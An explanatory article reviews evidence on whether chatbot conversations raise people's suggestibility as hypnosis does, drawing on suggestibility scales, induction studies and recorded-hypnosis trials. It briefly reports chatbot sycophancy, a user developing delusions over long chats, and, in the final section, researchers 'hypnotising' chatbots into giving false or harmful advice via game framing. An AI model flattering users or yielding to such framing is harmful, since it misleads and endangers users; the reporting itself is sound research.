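# Can AI chatbots make people more suggestible, as hypnosis does?

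## What would it mean for a chatbot to raise suggestibility?

Suggestibility is how strongly a person responds to suggestion. When a hypnotist says that an arm is too stiff to bend, some people find that they cannot bend it. When a police officer asks about the robber's red shirt, some witnesses come to remember a red shirt that nobody wore. Psychologists have measured both kinds of response with standard tests for decades. More recently, some users, commentators and researchers have compared long conversations with AI chatbots to hypnosis, and this comparison comes with a claim that chatbots make people more suggestible. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by measuring people's suggestibility before and after they talk to a chatbot. Most of the evidence is indirect, and how well it supports the claim depends on what exactly the claim means.

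The weakest version of the claim is that people respond to suggestions in a chatbot's replies. A stronger version is that talking to a chatbot makes people respond more to later suggestions, whether from the chatbot or from someone else. The strongest version is that the conversation does this through the same processes as hypnosis.

A chatbot raises a person's suggestibility if talking to it makes her respond more readily to other suggestions than she otherwise would. A person can respond to many suggestions without becoming more suggestible. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to get rid of head lice, the reply mentions that she may notice her own scalp starting to itch, and it does. She has responded to a suggestion, but she would probably have itched just as much if she had read the same sentence in a letter from the school. To find out whether the conversation made her more suggestible,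 we would need to compare how she reacts afterwards to another suggestion, such as her husband's remark that the milk smells a little off, with how she would have reacted without the chatbot. Even if she did smell sour milk more readily, that would not be evidence of hypnosis, since tiredness or a new worry about hygiene might have the same effect.

The chatbot in this example is a program built around a language model, a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text, uses the result to extend the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing. People then compare possible replies, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more probable. This second stage is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The model receives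 the conversation so far as input for each new reply. Many products also store notes or extracts from earlier conversations and add them to that input, so a reply in June may refer to something the user wrote in March. None of this requires an intention to influence anyone. If the reply contains the sentence about the itching scalp, the parent has received a suggestion regardless of what happened inside the machine.

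### Suggestion, persuasion and guessing what the experimenter wants

A suggestion is a communication that invites a person to experience, believe or remember something as if it were so, without giving reasons for it. The psychologist William McDougall's 1919 definition, which appears in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, likewise describes a person accepting a proposition with conviction but without logically adequate grounds. Acunzo and Terhune, in *A critical review of standardized measures of hypnotic suggestibility*, add that the person experiences the response as involuntary, which is important in hypnosis. Hypnotists therefore tend to phrase suggestions as things that happen to the listener, such as "your hand is getting heavier", rather than as instructions, such as "lower your hand".

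Persuasion changes beliefs or actions by giving arguments, evidence or appeals. If the chatbot's reply lists studies in which a certain shampoo failed, and the parent buys a comb instead, the reply has persuaded her. If the studies do not exist, it has also misinformed her, but it still persuaded her by giving reasons. The boundary between persuasion and suggestion is sometimes blurred. A user who accepts a statement because "the AI said so" is relying on authority, which is a sort of reason, but hypnosis researchers have also called the direct suggestions they give "prestige suggestions". The distinction still matters because when people change their minds after a well-argued exchange with a chatbot, the arguments alone may explain the change.

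Suggestibility is the difference between how strongly a person responds to a given suggestion and how they would respond without it. The comparison is necessary because someone told that their scalp itches might have felt an itch anyway. A chatbot raises suggestibility if it increases this difference, so a single measurement at the end of a conversation cannot show a rise.

Experiments on suggestion are also subject to demand characteristics, which the psychologist Martin Orne wrote about in 1962. These are cues in a study that let participants guess what result the researchers expect, and so influence what they do or report. A volunteer who is told that his arm will not bend knows what the hypnotist hopes to see, and he may hold it stiff out of politeness. A volunteer who has read about AI and hypnosis, and who takes a suggestibility test straight after a session with a chatbot, could likewise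 give the expected responses. Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, point out that people may also respond to such cues by producing real experiences rather than pretending, which makes the problem harder to remove by asking participants to be honest.

### How psychologists score responses to direct suggestions

Hypnotic suggestibility is how responsive a person is to standard suggestions after a hypnotic induction. The induction is the opening procedure of hypnosis and usually consists of instructions to relax, focus and expect suggestions to work. Many researchers regard the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form C, from 1962, as the gold standard test. An examiner gives twelve suggestions to one person at a time and awards a point for each one passed. In the hand-lowering item, the examiner suggests that something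 heavy is weighing down the person's outstretched hand. The person passes if the hand sinks at least 15 centimetres within ten seconds, according to the criteria listed in *Preliminary study of relationships between hypnotic susceptibility and personality disorder functioning styles*. In the arm-rigidity item, the examiner suggests that the arm cannot bend, and the person passes if it bends less than 5 centimetres within ten seconds. In the mosquito-hallucination item, any grimace, movement or acknowledgement of the insect is a pass.

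These items differ enormously in difficulty. Schiltenwolf and her or his colleagues' scale is a descendant of the Stanford test

 from which its developers removed every reference to hypnosis, and it asks people to rate each experience from 0 to 5. Among the 299 German speakers whom Schiltenwolf and colleagues tested, the sinking hand averaged 3.6. A suggestion to hear "Happy Birthday" averaged 0.6, and a suggestion to see only two of three coloured balls averaged 0.3. Getting a hand to sink is easy, in other words, and getting someone to hallucinate is rare. The participants also responded without any hypnotic induction, so a chatbot user who responds to a direct suggestion has not thereby shown any sign of hypnosis.

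People differ as much as items do. "Highly suggestible" describes a person's position relative to a chosen group, so it has no fixed meaning across studies. The Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility adapts the Stanford procedure for groups, whose members score themselves. *HGSHS-5:G* (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies that had used the Harvard scale, with 1,963 participants. On a score from 0 to 11, 12% were low (3 or less), 57% were in the middle and 31% were high (8 or more). The share of high scorers ranged from 17% in one study to 48% in another. Some researchers instead fix the share in advance. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* counted the top 15% of its students as high, which put the cutoff at 5.35 out of 10 on the Sussex-Waterloo scale, which is also related to the Stanford test.

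The chosen group is usually narrow. Three quarters of the people in the pooled Harvard data were 30 or younger, and many were students. Zech and colleagues also looked at four studies that gave a five-item short version to 428 people, most of them surgical patients. Of these people, 37% responded to none of the five suggestions, compared with 13% of those who had the same items as part of the full test. At a meeting about hypnosis, 56% of those tested scored high. Age, setting and the shorter test may all contribute to these gaps, and the data don't show how much each one matters. Still, the gaps are a reason not to assume that chatbot users in general respond like psychology students in a hypnosis study.

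Pass-or-fail scoring also makes a change harder to detect. Acunzo and Terhune argue that a person's response to the same suggestion varies from one occasion to the next, so someone near the threshold will fail about half the time. They cite an older scale that tested one suggestion, a compulsion to speak a certain word on cue, seven times. Of the participants, 64% never responded, 11% responded once, 13% two to four times, and 12% five or more times. If someone fails an item before a conversation with a chatbot and passes it afterwards, the difference may just be this ordinary variation.

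These scales also don't measure exactly what their names imply. *Definitions of hypnosis and hypnotizability and their relation to suggestion and suggestibility* (Kirsch, Cardeña and colleagues, 2011) notes that the scales record how people respond after an induction, but not how the same people would have responded without one. The paper compares this to intelligence testing, where rapport with the examiner raises IQ scores slightly, but an IQ score is not a measure of rapport. Likewise, a high suggestibility score after an hour with a chatbot would not measure the effect of the conversation.

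In that statement, twelve researchers agreed that the usual definitions of hypnosis were inconsistent but disagreed about how to fix them. Six preferred a narrow definition, on which hypnosis requires an induction. Four leaned towards a broad one, on which responding to direct suggestions is itself hypnosis, and two defined it by the context. On the broad definition, a user who responds to a direct suggestion in a chatbot's reply is already undergoing hypnosis, so the strongest claim about chatbots means no more than the weakest. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that one could also no longer say that hypnosis raises suggestibility. Asking whether chatbots raise suggestibility *as hypnosis does* therefore requires the narrow definition, with the conversation taking the place of the induction.

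### Leading questions, and a correlation close to zero

Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept misleading questions and to change answers under pressure in an interview. The standard measure is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) describes. The participant hears or reads a short story about a woman who is attacked by robbers while on holiday in Spain, and recalls as much of it as possible. The examiner then asks twenty questions, fifteen of which are misleading. Ten of the misleading questions suggest something that isn't in the story, and five offer a choice between two wrong answers. The examiner then tells the participant that they have made a number of errors, however accurate their answers were, and asks all twenty questions again.

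Yield 1 is the number of misleading questions that the participant accepts in the first round. Yield 2 is the same count after the criticism. Shift is the number of answers, out of twenty, that change between the rounds in either direction. The total score is Yield 1 plus Shift, so it covers both accepting false details and giving way to pressure.

When Hein and colleagues gave the test online to 560 students, the average participant accepted 1.4 of the 15 misleading questions, and 2.0 after the criticism. These scores are very low compared with those in other studies. Online versions in English and Japanese had also produced lower Yield scores than the face-to-face test, though higher Shift scores. Hein and colleagues suggest that written criticism on a screen may exert less social pressure than criticism from an interviewer. This is only loosely relevant to chatbots. Their users also mostly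 read text on a screen, but unlike a chatbot, a fixed questionnaire doesn't reply to participants or adapt its next question to their answers.

The evidence suggests that giving way to leading questions has little to do with being a good hypnotic subject. In *Revisiting the domain of suggestion*, Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025) combined 55 correlations between suggestibility scales from 18 studies. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. Tests of direct suggestion, with or without hypnosis, correlated with one another at 0.62. Tests of interrogative suggestibility correlated at 0.86, partly because nearly all researchers use versions of the same scale. Direct and interrogative tests correlated with each other at 0.07, so scores on one account for about half of one per cent of the variation in the other.

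The figure of 0.07 comes from only nine correlations, several of them from the same studies, and just one study in the whole collection corrected for participants who merely went along with the suggestion. But the nine correlations agree closely, and other kinds of evidence also suggest that interrogative and direct suggestibility are largely separate. People with higher intelligence tend to have lower interrogative scores, while direct suggestibility is unrelated to intelligence. Patients with dissociative disorders respond unusually strongly to direct suggestions but score normally on leading questions. Patients with psychosis show the reverse pattern.

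Stein and colleagues note that the everyday meaning of "suggestible" is closer to interrogative suggestibility. Someone who worries that chatbots make people suggestible is probably thinking of users who accept false details or give way when contradicted. The comparison with hypnosis concerns a different kind of response, such as feeling an arm stiffen or sensing a mosquito that isn't there when this is suggested. An experiment could find that chatbot use raises Yield scores without showing whether people had become easier to hypnotise.

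## How does hypnosis change responses to suggestion, and can a machine deliver it?

Hypnosis normally starts with the hypnotist explaining what will happen and the other person agreeing to take part. In *The use of audio self-hypnosis to promote weight loss*, Antoun, El Zouki and Saadeh (2022) gave people recordings to play at home, but first told them that they could stop at any time and could reject any suggestion. The induction comes next. In *The causal role of affect sharing in driving vicarious fear learning*, a trained hypnotist sat beside each participant and spent 15 minutes suggesting that they focus their attention, relax and close their eyes.

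The participants then opened their eyes and watched videos of someone going through an experiment with electric shocks. For part of the session, the hypnotist also suggested that they would feel whatever the person on the screen felt, as if emotions could pass between them through an open window. After the videos, the hypnotist cancelled this suggestion by telling them that they were now as open as they had been at the start. Hypnotists cancel suggestions because some can outlast the session. They can also use this by giving a posthypnotic suggestion, which takes effect later, for example when the person hears a bell.

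Someone whose arm rises after a suggestion that it is getting lighter may say that it floated up by itself. Many researchers regard this feeling of involuntariness as the mark of a genuine response, but people don't always have it. *Nuances and Uncertainties regarding Hypnotic Inductions* (Terhune and Cardeña, 2016) cites a study in which people made as many as 20% of their responses on a standard test completely voluntarily. An observer can't tell just from seeing the arm rise whether the response was voluntary.

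### How much does the induction add?

Researchers test the effect of a hypnotic induction by giving people the same suggestions with and without it. Clark Hull, the American psychologist who began modern hypnosis research, concluded in 1933 that hypnosis raises suggestibility only to a fairly small degree. In *Bayes to the rescue*, Martin and Dienes combined the results of four experiments that other researchers published between 1961 and 1999. On average, people responded to 1.46 more suggestions out of ten after a standard induction than without one. The standard error was 0.20, so the true average is probably between about 1.1 and 1.9.

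Ernest Hilgard and Charles Tart ran one of these four experiments in 1966, comparing an induction with instructions to use one's imagination. The induction raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations when the same people went through both conditions, and by 0.42 when separate groups were compared. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect. But according to Kirsch and Braffman (2001), in *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability*, people respond to suggestion almost as much without hypnosis as with it, and those who respond strongly in one condition tend to do so in the other.

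Some researchers suspected that this similarity was misleading, because good hypnotic subjects might slip into hypnosis as soon as they hear a suggestion, even without an induction. Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008), in *Slipping into trance*, tested this in two experiments. In one, they chose ten highly suggestible students from about 400 and asked them to see colour in a grey pattern and to see a coloured pattern as grey. After an induction, nine of the ten reported having been hypnotised. Without an induction none did, yet they still reported more colour in the grey pattern than in the coloured one. Ten people are too few to show whether the induction strengthened the effect, but these students could evidently respond to a difficult suggestion without feeling hypnotised.

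In the other experiment, 136 students received either an induction or a warning to stay alert and to come out of anything that felt like hypnosis. They then all heard the same seven suggestions. Students given the induction passed 1.73 on average, and those given the warning passed 1.20. Kirsch and colleagues doubt that a difference of half a suggestion has much practical significance. That seems a little dismissive, since the warned students passed about 30% fewer. But the groups did not differ reliably in how strongly they felt the suggested effects or in how involuntary their responses seemed. They differed more in how hypnotised they said they felt, with average ratings of 1.17 after the induction and 0.41 after the warning on a scale from 0 to 4.

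These averages also include people who became less responsive. Terhune and Cardeña report that in Braffman and Kirsch's 1999 experiment, suggestibility rose after an induction in about 45% of participants and fell in about 28%. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between tests, but an induction clearly doesn't affect everyone the same way.

The effect of an induction may also depend on the suggestion. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. Suggestion can reduce this delay, and it works about as well without hypnosis. But when Connors and others suggested to people that they would see a stranger in the mirror, the suggestion was eight times more effective after an induction. In another experiment on suggested delusions, roughly the same number of people responded with and without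 an induction, but they responded faster with one. Terhune and Cardeña therefore expect inductions to help more with hard suggestions, such as hallucinations, than with easy ones, such as a sinking hand. If so, an average over ten mixed suggestions understates the effect on the hard ones.

Doctors have less use for inductions than experimenters do, partly because they have less time. According to *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine*, the inductions in the classic tests take up to 20 minutes, but several clinicians have had good results giving patients suggestions without an explicit induction. Inductions have a modest effect, so a "hypnosis-like" effect from a chatbot would also be modest. If an hour of conversation were as effective as a standard induction, we should expect the average user to pass one or two more suggestions out of ten, and some users to pass fewer than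 before.

### Relaxation, expectation and the word "hypnosis"

In most inductions used in research, people are told that the procedure is hypnosis and encouraged to relax, focus and be receptive. The relaxation appears to be unnecessary. In some experiments, participants pedalled an exercise bike while the experimenter told them they were becoming more and more alert, and these inductions were about as effective as the usual relaxing ones. Encouraging people to become absorbed, or to think less critically, seems to help. When Brown and others added such suggestions to a relaxation induction in 2001, both increased suggestibility more than further relaxation did, and reducing critical thinking worked best.

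*Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?* (Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people responded more to suggestions when researchers called a procedure hypnosis than when they called the same procedure a control. In one study, people who took a test described as hypnosis scored the same whether or not it included an induction. In another, Baker and Kirsch gave some participants a placebo pill and told them it was a hypnotic drug that increases suggestibility. Suggestions for pain relief worked as well after the pill as after a standard induction.

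Irving Kirsch attributes such results to response expectancy, the expectation of responding automatically, which can help produce the response. Someone who takes a sugar pill for a headache may feel better because she expects to, and on this theory an induction works in much the same way. In 1989, Wickless and Kirsch tried to strengthen this expectation directly. They told participants that very responsive people might notice changes in the lighting, then secretly changed it, so that anyone who noticed had what looked like proof of being responsive to hypnosis. This increased suggestibility, although Terhune and Cardeña describe the overall evidence from such manipulations as mixed.

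Some sham inductions have worked slightly less well than real ones on some measures. When other researchers used fake brain-wave feedback as an induction, participants passed slightly fewer suggestions than people given ordinary inductions, though they did not report significantly weaker experiences. White noise presented as hypnosis prepared people for pain-relief suggestions as well as a relaxing induction did, but they felt slightly less deeply hypnotised. Expectations could also explain the result of the mirror experiment. Kekecs and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind compare hypnosis with a procedure that nobody calls hypnosis, so people expect different things from the two.

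One result in *Slipping into trance* fits the expectancy theory less well. Just before the suggestions began, the students who had received the induction expected to respond to 3.03 of them, while those who had received the warning expected to respond to 3.41. Yet the induction group passed slightly more. At least in this case, people's expectations of how many suggestions they would pass can't explain the difference between the groups.

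### Why does the response feel involuntary?

The psychologist Nicholas Spanos thought of hypnosis as a social role. In his view, people know roughly how a hypnotised person behaves, and they use ordinary imagination and effort to behave that way. The situation and the wording of the suggestions then encourage them to interpret what they did as something that happened to them. Spanos's test of suggestibility has an induction that emphasises cooperation and tells participants that they remain in full control. In 1986, he and his colleagues found that this induction worked as well as the Stanford induction, which emphasises relaxation. In a later comparison with two other inductions, however, after Spanos's induction more people scored low and participants felt less deeply hypnotised. That result would make sense if people adjust their behaviour to the role described to them, but it would also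 make sense if there is a special hypnotic state and Spanos's induction is worse at producing it.

The social-role theory does not imply that people are faking. McGeown and others found in 2012 that suggested hallucinations increased activity in visual areas of the brain even without hypnosis, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenter. Their result also gives some reason to doubt that such responses require a special state.

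Hilgard explained involuntariness by dissociation, in which one part of the mind carries out the suggestion and the part that reports on the experience doesn't notice. In a later version, dissociated control theory, the suggestion triggers the action more directly, with less involvement from the processes that normally plan and supervise what we do. On either version, we might expect people who often dissociate, for example by losing track of what they are doing, to be good hypnotic subjects.

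The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Patients with dissociative disorders respond strongly to suggestion, as predicted, and people with post-traumatic disorders also tend to have high hypnotic suggestibility. But among healthy people, scores on a questionnaire about everyday dissociation do not correlate significantly with hypnotic suggestibility, as Hypnosis and Suggestion's *How best to explain hypnotic susceptibility* points out. People may be highly suggestible for different reasons, which would reconcile these findings. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* describes at least two highly suggestible groups, one with strong dissociative tendencies and one that relies on vivid imagination. If only some highly suggestible people are dissociative, a correlation across everyone could easily disappear. An older prediction is that the dissociative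 group should gain more from an induction than the imaginative one, but Terhune and Cardeña knew of no direct test of it.

According to Zoltan Dienes's cold control theory, hypnosis is unusual because people are mistaken about their own intentions. A person whose arm rises in response to a suggestion is performing an ordinary, intentional action, but she believes she isn't intending to do anything. People who push the glass across a Ouija board and sincerely believe that it is moving by itself make a similar mistake. Palfi, Moga and colleagues (2019), in *Can hypnotic suggestibility be measured online?*, note that on this theory the feeling of involuntariness makes a response hypnotic, whether or not there was an induction.

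Cold control theory predicts that people who are good at noticing their intentions, as experienced meditators may be, will be harder to hypnotise. It also predicts that disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in monitoring and control, will increase suggestibility. Dissociated control theory makes the same prediction about disrupting this area, and a similar one about meditators if meditation strengthens it. Confirming these predictions could therefore support both theories over others, but wouldn't decide between the two.

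Recordings of brain activity have not settled the matter either. Kekecs and colleagues cite studies that link deeper hypnosis to weaker gamma waves, which are fast oscillations in the brain's electrical activity, and another that links greater hypnotic effects to stronger gamma waves. Some studies find that theta waves, which are slower, increase during an induction, but at least one finds that they don't. *Redefining hypnosis* (Geagea, Ogez and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers still have no consensus on whether hypnosis involves a distinctive state. Nobody can currently establish from electrode readings that a person is hypnotised, whether they have been listening to a hypnotist or typing to a chatbot.

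### Does a conversational style work better?

The American psychiatrist Milton Erickson popularized a form of hypnosis that often has no obvious induction. Ericksonian hypnotists use stories, metaphors and permissive wording. Instead of telling someone that her eyelids are getting heavy, they might remark that it is pleasant to close one's eyes at the end of the day, and that her eyelids may or may not feel heavy. There is only weak evidence that this style is especially powerful, though many clinicians believe it is. If they are right, ordinary-looking conversation could be more hypnotic than the formal procedures used in the laboratory.

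Lynn, Neufeld and Matyi compared direct and indirect inductions in 1987. Converted to a ten-point scale, scores after the two inductions differed by 0.01 of a suggestion, with a standard error of 0.3. A result this close to zero could mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too imprecise to find one. Martin and Dienes therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. They needed to know how large a difference supporters of indirect inductions would expect, so they asked hypnotherapists to suppose that a group scored 5 out of 10 after a standard induction and to predict its score after an indirect one. The 14 who answered in full predicted an average increase of 0.73, though their predictions varied widely.

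The 1987 result was about four times as probable if the two inductions were equally good as if the hypnotherapists were right. Martin and Dienes also tried assuming that a better induction might improve on the standard one by roughly as much as the standard one improves on having none. The result was then about five times as probable if there was no difference. By convention, a factor of three or more counts as moderate evidence. This is a single experiment, so it doesn't rule out that indirect suggestion suits some patients better. Martin and Dienes thought more research was needed to tell whether several other unusual inductions were better or worse than the standard one.

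Terhune and Cardeña later found no good evidence for the clinicians' view that indirect inductions increase suggestibility more than direct ones, and they cite a study in which direct inductions produced greater spontaneous changes in consciousness. Successful treatments with indirect suggestions don't show that these work better unless they are compared with direct ones. *Talking to the senses*, for instance, describes how mainly indirect suggestions were used successfully against tactile extinction, a condition in which people fail to notice a touch on one side of the body when the other side is touched at the same time. It acknowledges that direct suggestions might also have worked.

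### Obedience and memory

Many people fear that a hypnotist could make them act against their will. Geagea and colleagues report this fear among students in America, Australia and Europe, and trace it partly to stage hypnosis. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans published an experiment in which they asked hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands, and throw acid at a research assistant. Most tried to do all three, but so did people whom the researchers had only asked to pretend to be hypnotised, so the result doesn't show that hypnosis made the first group comply.

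The participants later explained that they had trusted the experimenters to keep everyone safe, and the experimenters had taken hidden precautions. Their obedience shows that people will do alarming things for someone they trust in a setting that seems safe, but it is not evidence that hypnosis can override a person's will. The experiment also does not rule out that hypnosis adds to social pressure, because almost everyone in the comparison group complied, leaving little room for hypnosis to increase compliance. Anyone who attributes a harmful act to hypnosis, or to something like it, therefore needs to ask what the same person would have done without it.

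Hypnosis is also an unreliable aid to memory. Hypnotised people often recall more about an event, but much of what they add is wrong, and they may become more confident without becoming more accurate. The hypnotic setting encourages them to imagine the event vividly and to treat whatever comes to mind as a memory. Police forces once used hypnosis to help witnesses remember, but many courts now restrict or exclude the resulting testimony. People also form false memories when asked leading questions in ordinary interviews, so an inaccurate memory is not in itself a sign of hypnosis.

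### Hypnosis by recording and by computer

A computer or a recording can deliver hypnosis. In 1995 Grant and Nash published the Computer-Assisted Hypnosis Scale, in which a computer administers the induction and the suggestions. They compared it with the Stanford test and judged it a sound measure of hypnotic ability. Palfi and colleagues cite several studies in which people scored about the same whether they heard a recording or a live hypnotist.

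Their own experiment tested whether people still respond to suggestions when they are alone at home. They invited psychology students who had already taken a suggestibility test in a group, and 71 provided usable results in a second test. Of these, 26 took it in a small room at the university with an experimenter present, and 45 took it online in their own rooms. Everyone listened to the same 28-minute recording through headphones. The average score was 3.44 out of 10 at the university and 3.13 at home.

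The difference is small, but the experiment was also small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 in favour of the students at home to 1.22 in favour of those at the university. If it were 1.22, removing the experimenter would lower scores nearly as much as removing the induction. Only about an eighth of those invited returned for a second test, and they may have been unusually interested in hypnosis. Still, some of the students at home scored high, so a computer voice can evidently elicit strong responses from people who are alone.

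Recorded hypnosis has also had some success as a treatment. Elkins, Arring and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Administered Hypnosis vs Sham Hypnosis for Hot Flashes*, randomly assigned 250 postmenopausal women to recordings of either 20-minute hypnosis sessions, with a relaxing induction and images of coolness, or white noise labelled as hypnosis. Both groups received similar educational material. The women kept diaries of their hot flashes, from which the researchers calculated a score combining frequency and severity.

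After six weeks the score had fallen by 53% in the hypnosis group and 41% in the white-noise group, and after twelve weeks by 61% and 44%. Elkins and colleagues write in their summary that hypnosis was significantly better at six weeks, but their main test, which compared how the two groups changed over the whole period, gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some other comparisons did meet that threshold. For example, 60% of the women in the hypnosis group who completed the trial had at least halved their score by week twelve, compared with 42% in the other group. The difference was also clearer among the 62 women with a history of breast cancer. The trial provides some evidence that the recordings helped, but less than its summary implies.

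Elkins and colleagues attribute the white-noise group's large improvement to the placebo effect, and calling the noise "hypnosis" may well have contributed. But the trial had no untreated group, and only women having at least four hot flashes a day, or 28 a week, could join. Some of them probably joined during a bad spell and would have improved anyway. The sham also lacked a voice, an induction and any mention of coolness, so the trial can't show which of these explains the difference between the groups.

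Other trials have had weaker comparisons. Schepanski, Bogdanski and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting relaxation through essential oil-enhanced digital hypnotherapy*, recruited 504 adults in Germany for a four-week online programme. Those who listened to recorded hypnotherapy ended up about a third of a standard deviation calmer than a control group. But their sessions lasted 11 minutes after a longer introduction, while the control group had a five-minute pause. The pause included no suggestions, and nobody told the control group it was hypnosis. A longer rest or higher expectations might explain some or all of the effect.

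Antoun and colleagues came closer to isolating what hypnosis adds, but their trial was too small. Both groups received 15-minute recordings by the same hypnotist with the same advice on diet and exercise. Both recordings started with an induction, but the hypnosis recording added posthypnotic suggestions and steps to deepen the hypnosis. After three weeks, the hypnosis group had lost 0.63 kilograms on average and the control group had lost nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 46 of the 65 participants returned for the final visit, and about a third of them had listened every day.

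None of these treatment trials measured whether the recordings made people more suggestible. A woman may have fewer hot flashes because she has learned to relax or sleeps better. *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response*, a secondary analysis of hypnosis treatment for mild to moderate depression, suggests that patients don't need to be highly suggestible to benefit. The success of a hypnosis app would therefore be weak evidence that it had changed how its users respond to suggestions.

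The recordings in these trials also play the same words to everyone, whereas a language model could ask how the listener's arm feels and choose its next sentence based on the answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Hypnosis*, a November 2024 article from the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis (ASCH), proposed that AI could write scripts for individual patients and help therapists adjust a session as it goes on. The article also warned of false memories and unintended suggestions, and it listed comparing AI-assisted with traditional hypnotherapy as research still to be done.

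Adapting to the listener may not make people respond more. In 1989, Van Der Does and others let human hypnotists use whatever procedure and wording seemed right for each person. The people they hypnotized did not score significantly higher than those who had received the standard induction.

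## How does a chatbot conversation resemble hypnosis, and where does it differ?

People who volunteer for hypnosis research or download a hypnosis recording expect to be hypnotized, while someone who asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter does not. Whether the chatbot conversation could still count as hypnosis depends partly on the definition. *Touching the unconscious in the unconscious* quotes a committee of the American Psychological Association, which defined hypnosis as a state of focused attention and reduced awareness of one's surroundings, with "an enhanced capacity for response to suggestion". By that definition, we can't call a conversation hypnosis until we know whether it raises suggestibility, which is the question we are trying to answer. A textbook from Macmillan instead describes hypnosis as a cooperative social interaction in which one person responds to another's suggestions.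 It quotes the psychologist John Kihlstrom, who compares the hypnotist to "a sort of coach or tutor". Many chatbot conversations resemble coaching or tutoring, but that resemblance alone doesn't make them hypnosis.

It is more informative to compare the two one feature at a time.

| Feature | Hypnosis | Ordinary chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and label | The person agrees to something called hypnosis | The user agrees to a chat, and nobody mentions hypnosis |
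| Attention | The hypnotist asks for it, often with eyes closed | Can be intense, but the user has to read and type |
| Rapport | The person follows the hypnotist | The chatbot tends to follow the user |
| Expectation | Responses will happen by themselves | Answers will be useful or correct |
| Content | Mostly from the hypnotist | From both sides |
| Feeling of involuntariness | Common, though not universal | Apparently unmeasured |
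| Duration | Often 15 to 30 minutes in research | From seconds to hundreds of hours |
| Ending | The hypnotist cancels the suggestions | The user stops typing |

The most important difference is probably that an ordinary chatbot conversation is not labelled "hypnosis". That label is one of the few things known to raise suggestibility. Users can introduce it themselves, for example by asking a chatbot to hypnotise them, or by reading that chatbots put people into trances and then waiting for it to happen.

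The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of subliminal techniques, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that it would be difficult to prove that a chatbot uses them, because users consciously read everything it writes. This doesn't count against the comparison with hypnosis, because a hypnotist's suggestions are also audible. According to cold control theory, hypnotised people are unaware of their own intention to respond to the suggestions.

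Chatbot users bring a different kind of expectation, mainly that the answers will be right. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, argue that people treat a chatbot's output as testimony and give it more weight the more reliable it seems. They think design choices such as memory, a consistent personality and a friendly tone can all add to that weight. If so, the same unsupported statement might change a user's mind more after a month of pleasant conversations than on the first day. That would be a kind of increased suggestibility, but growing trust would explain it without hypnosis. Trust in a chatbot also needn't spread to other sources, so the parent in the earlier example might be no quicker to smell sour milk when her husband mentions it. So far this is a theory about how beliefs change, and an experiment would be needed to show whether the effect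 exists.

Rapport also works differently with a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) notes that chatbots change their position too readily when challenged, and that a user who dislikes a chatbot's personality can give it new instructions or start again. A hypnotist who suggested that someone's arm was too stiff to bend, then agreed with them when they bent it, would be unlikely to succeed. But the same paper warns that users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may find it hard to tell when they should doubt it.

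There is little direct evidence about which kind of rapport matters. *Technological folie à deux* cites one study in which people answered general-knowledge questions. Those who thought of the chatbot as intelligent were more inclined to change their beliefs, while thinking of it as conscious predicted this less well. Believing a chatbot is intelligent gives people a reason to accept its answers, so this result looks more like deference to an expert than a response to suggestion.

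The feeling of involuntariness is harder to compare. People don't usually decide to be convinced by a chatbot's reply, but the same is true of ordinary beliefs, such as believing a bus timetable. In hypnosis, an action people normally do on purpose, such as raising an arm, can feel involuntary. Hypnosis researchers have scales for rating this feeling, but no studies seem to have used them on chatbot users. Typing doesn't in principle prevent hypnosis, since people have responded to inductions while pedalling an exercise bike.

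Some chatbot conversations last much longer than any hypnosis session. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites a media report of a 47-year-old man, with no previous mental illness, who developed delusions over more than 300 hours of chatting. Augustin and colleagues argue that a human listener would eventually have grown tired or irritated, whereas a chatbot keeps replying. That much time allows for many kinds of influence, including argument, habit and flattery, so a long conversation may be more powerful than hypnosis but is also less like it.

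Unlike in hypnosis, nobody cancels the suggestions at the end of a chatbot conversation, and the chatbot's stored notes may bring the same theme back in a later one. This is a disadvantage, though a user can turn off the memory and open a new chat.

### When researchers "hypnotise" the chatbot

Because chatbots go along with their users so easily, some researchers have compared the chatbot, rather than the user, to a hypnotised person. Their work often comes up in discussions of AI and hypnosis, but it concerns the suggestibility of models. In 2023, security researchers at IBM said they had "hypnotised" several chatbots, meaning that they had got the chatbots to give false or harmful advice by presenting instructions as a game (El Atillah, *AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Bard can be 'hypnotised' to leak information*). *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) showed that many small,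 irrelevant differences in wording can together reverse a model's answer to an unrelated question.

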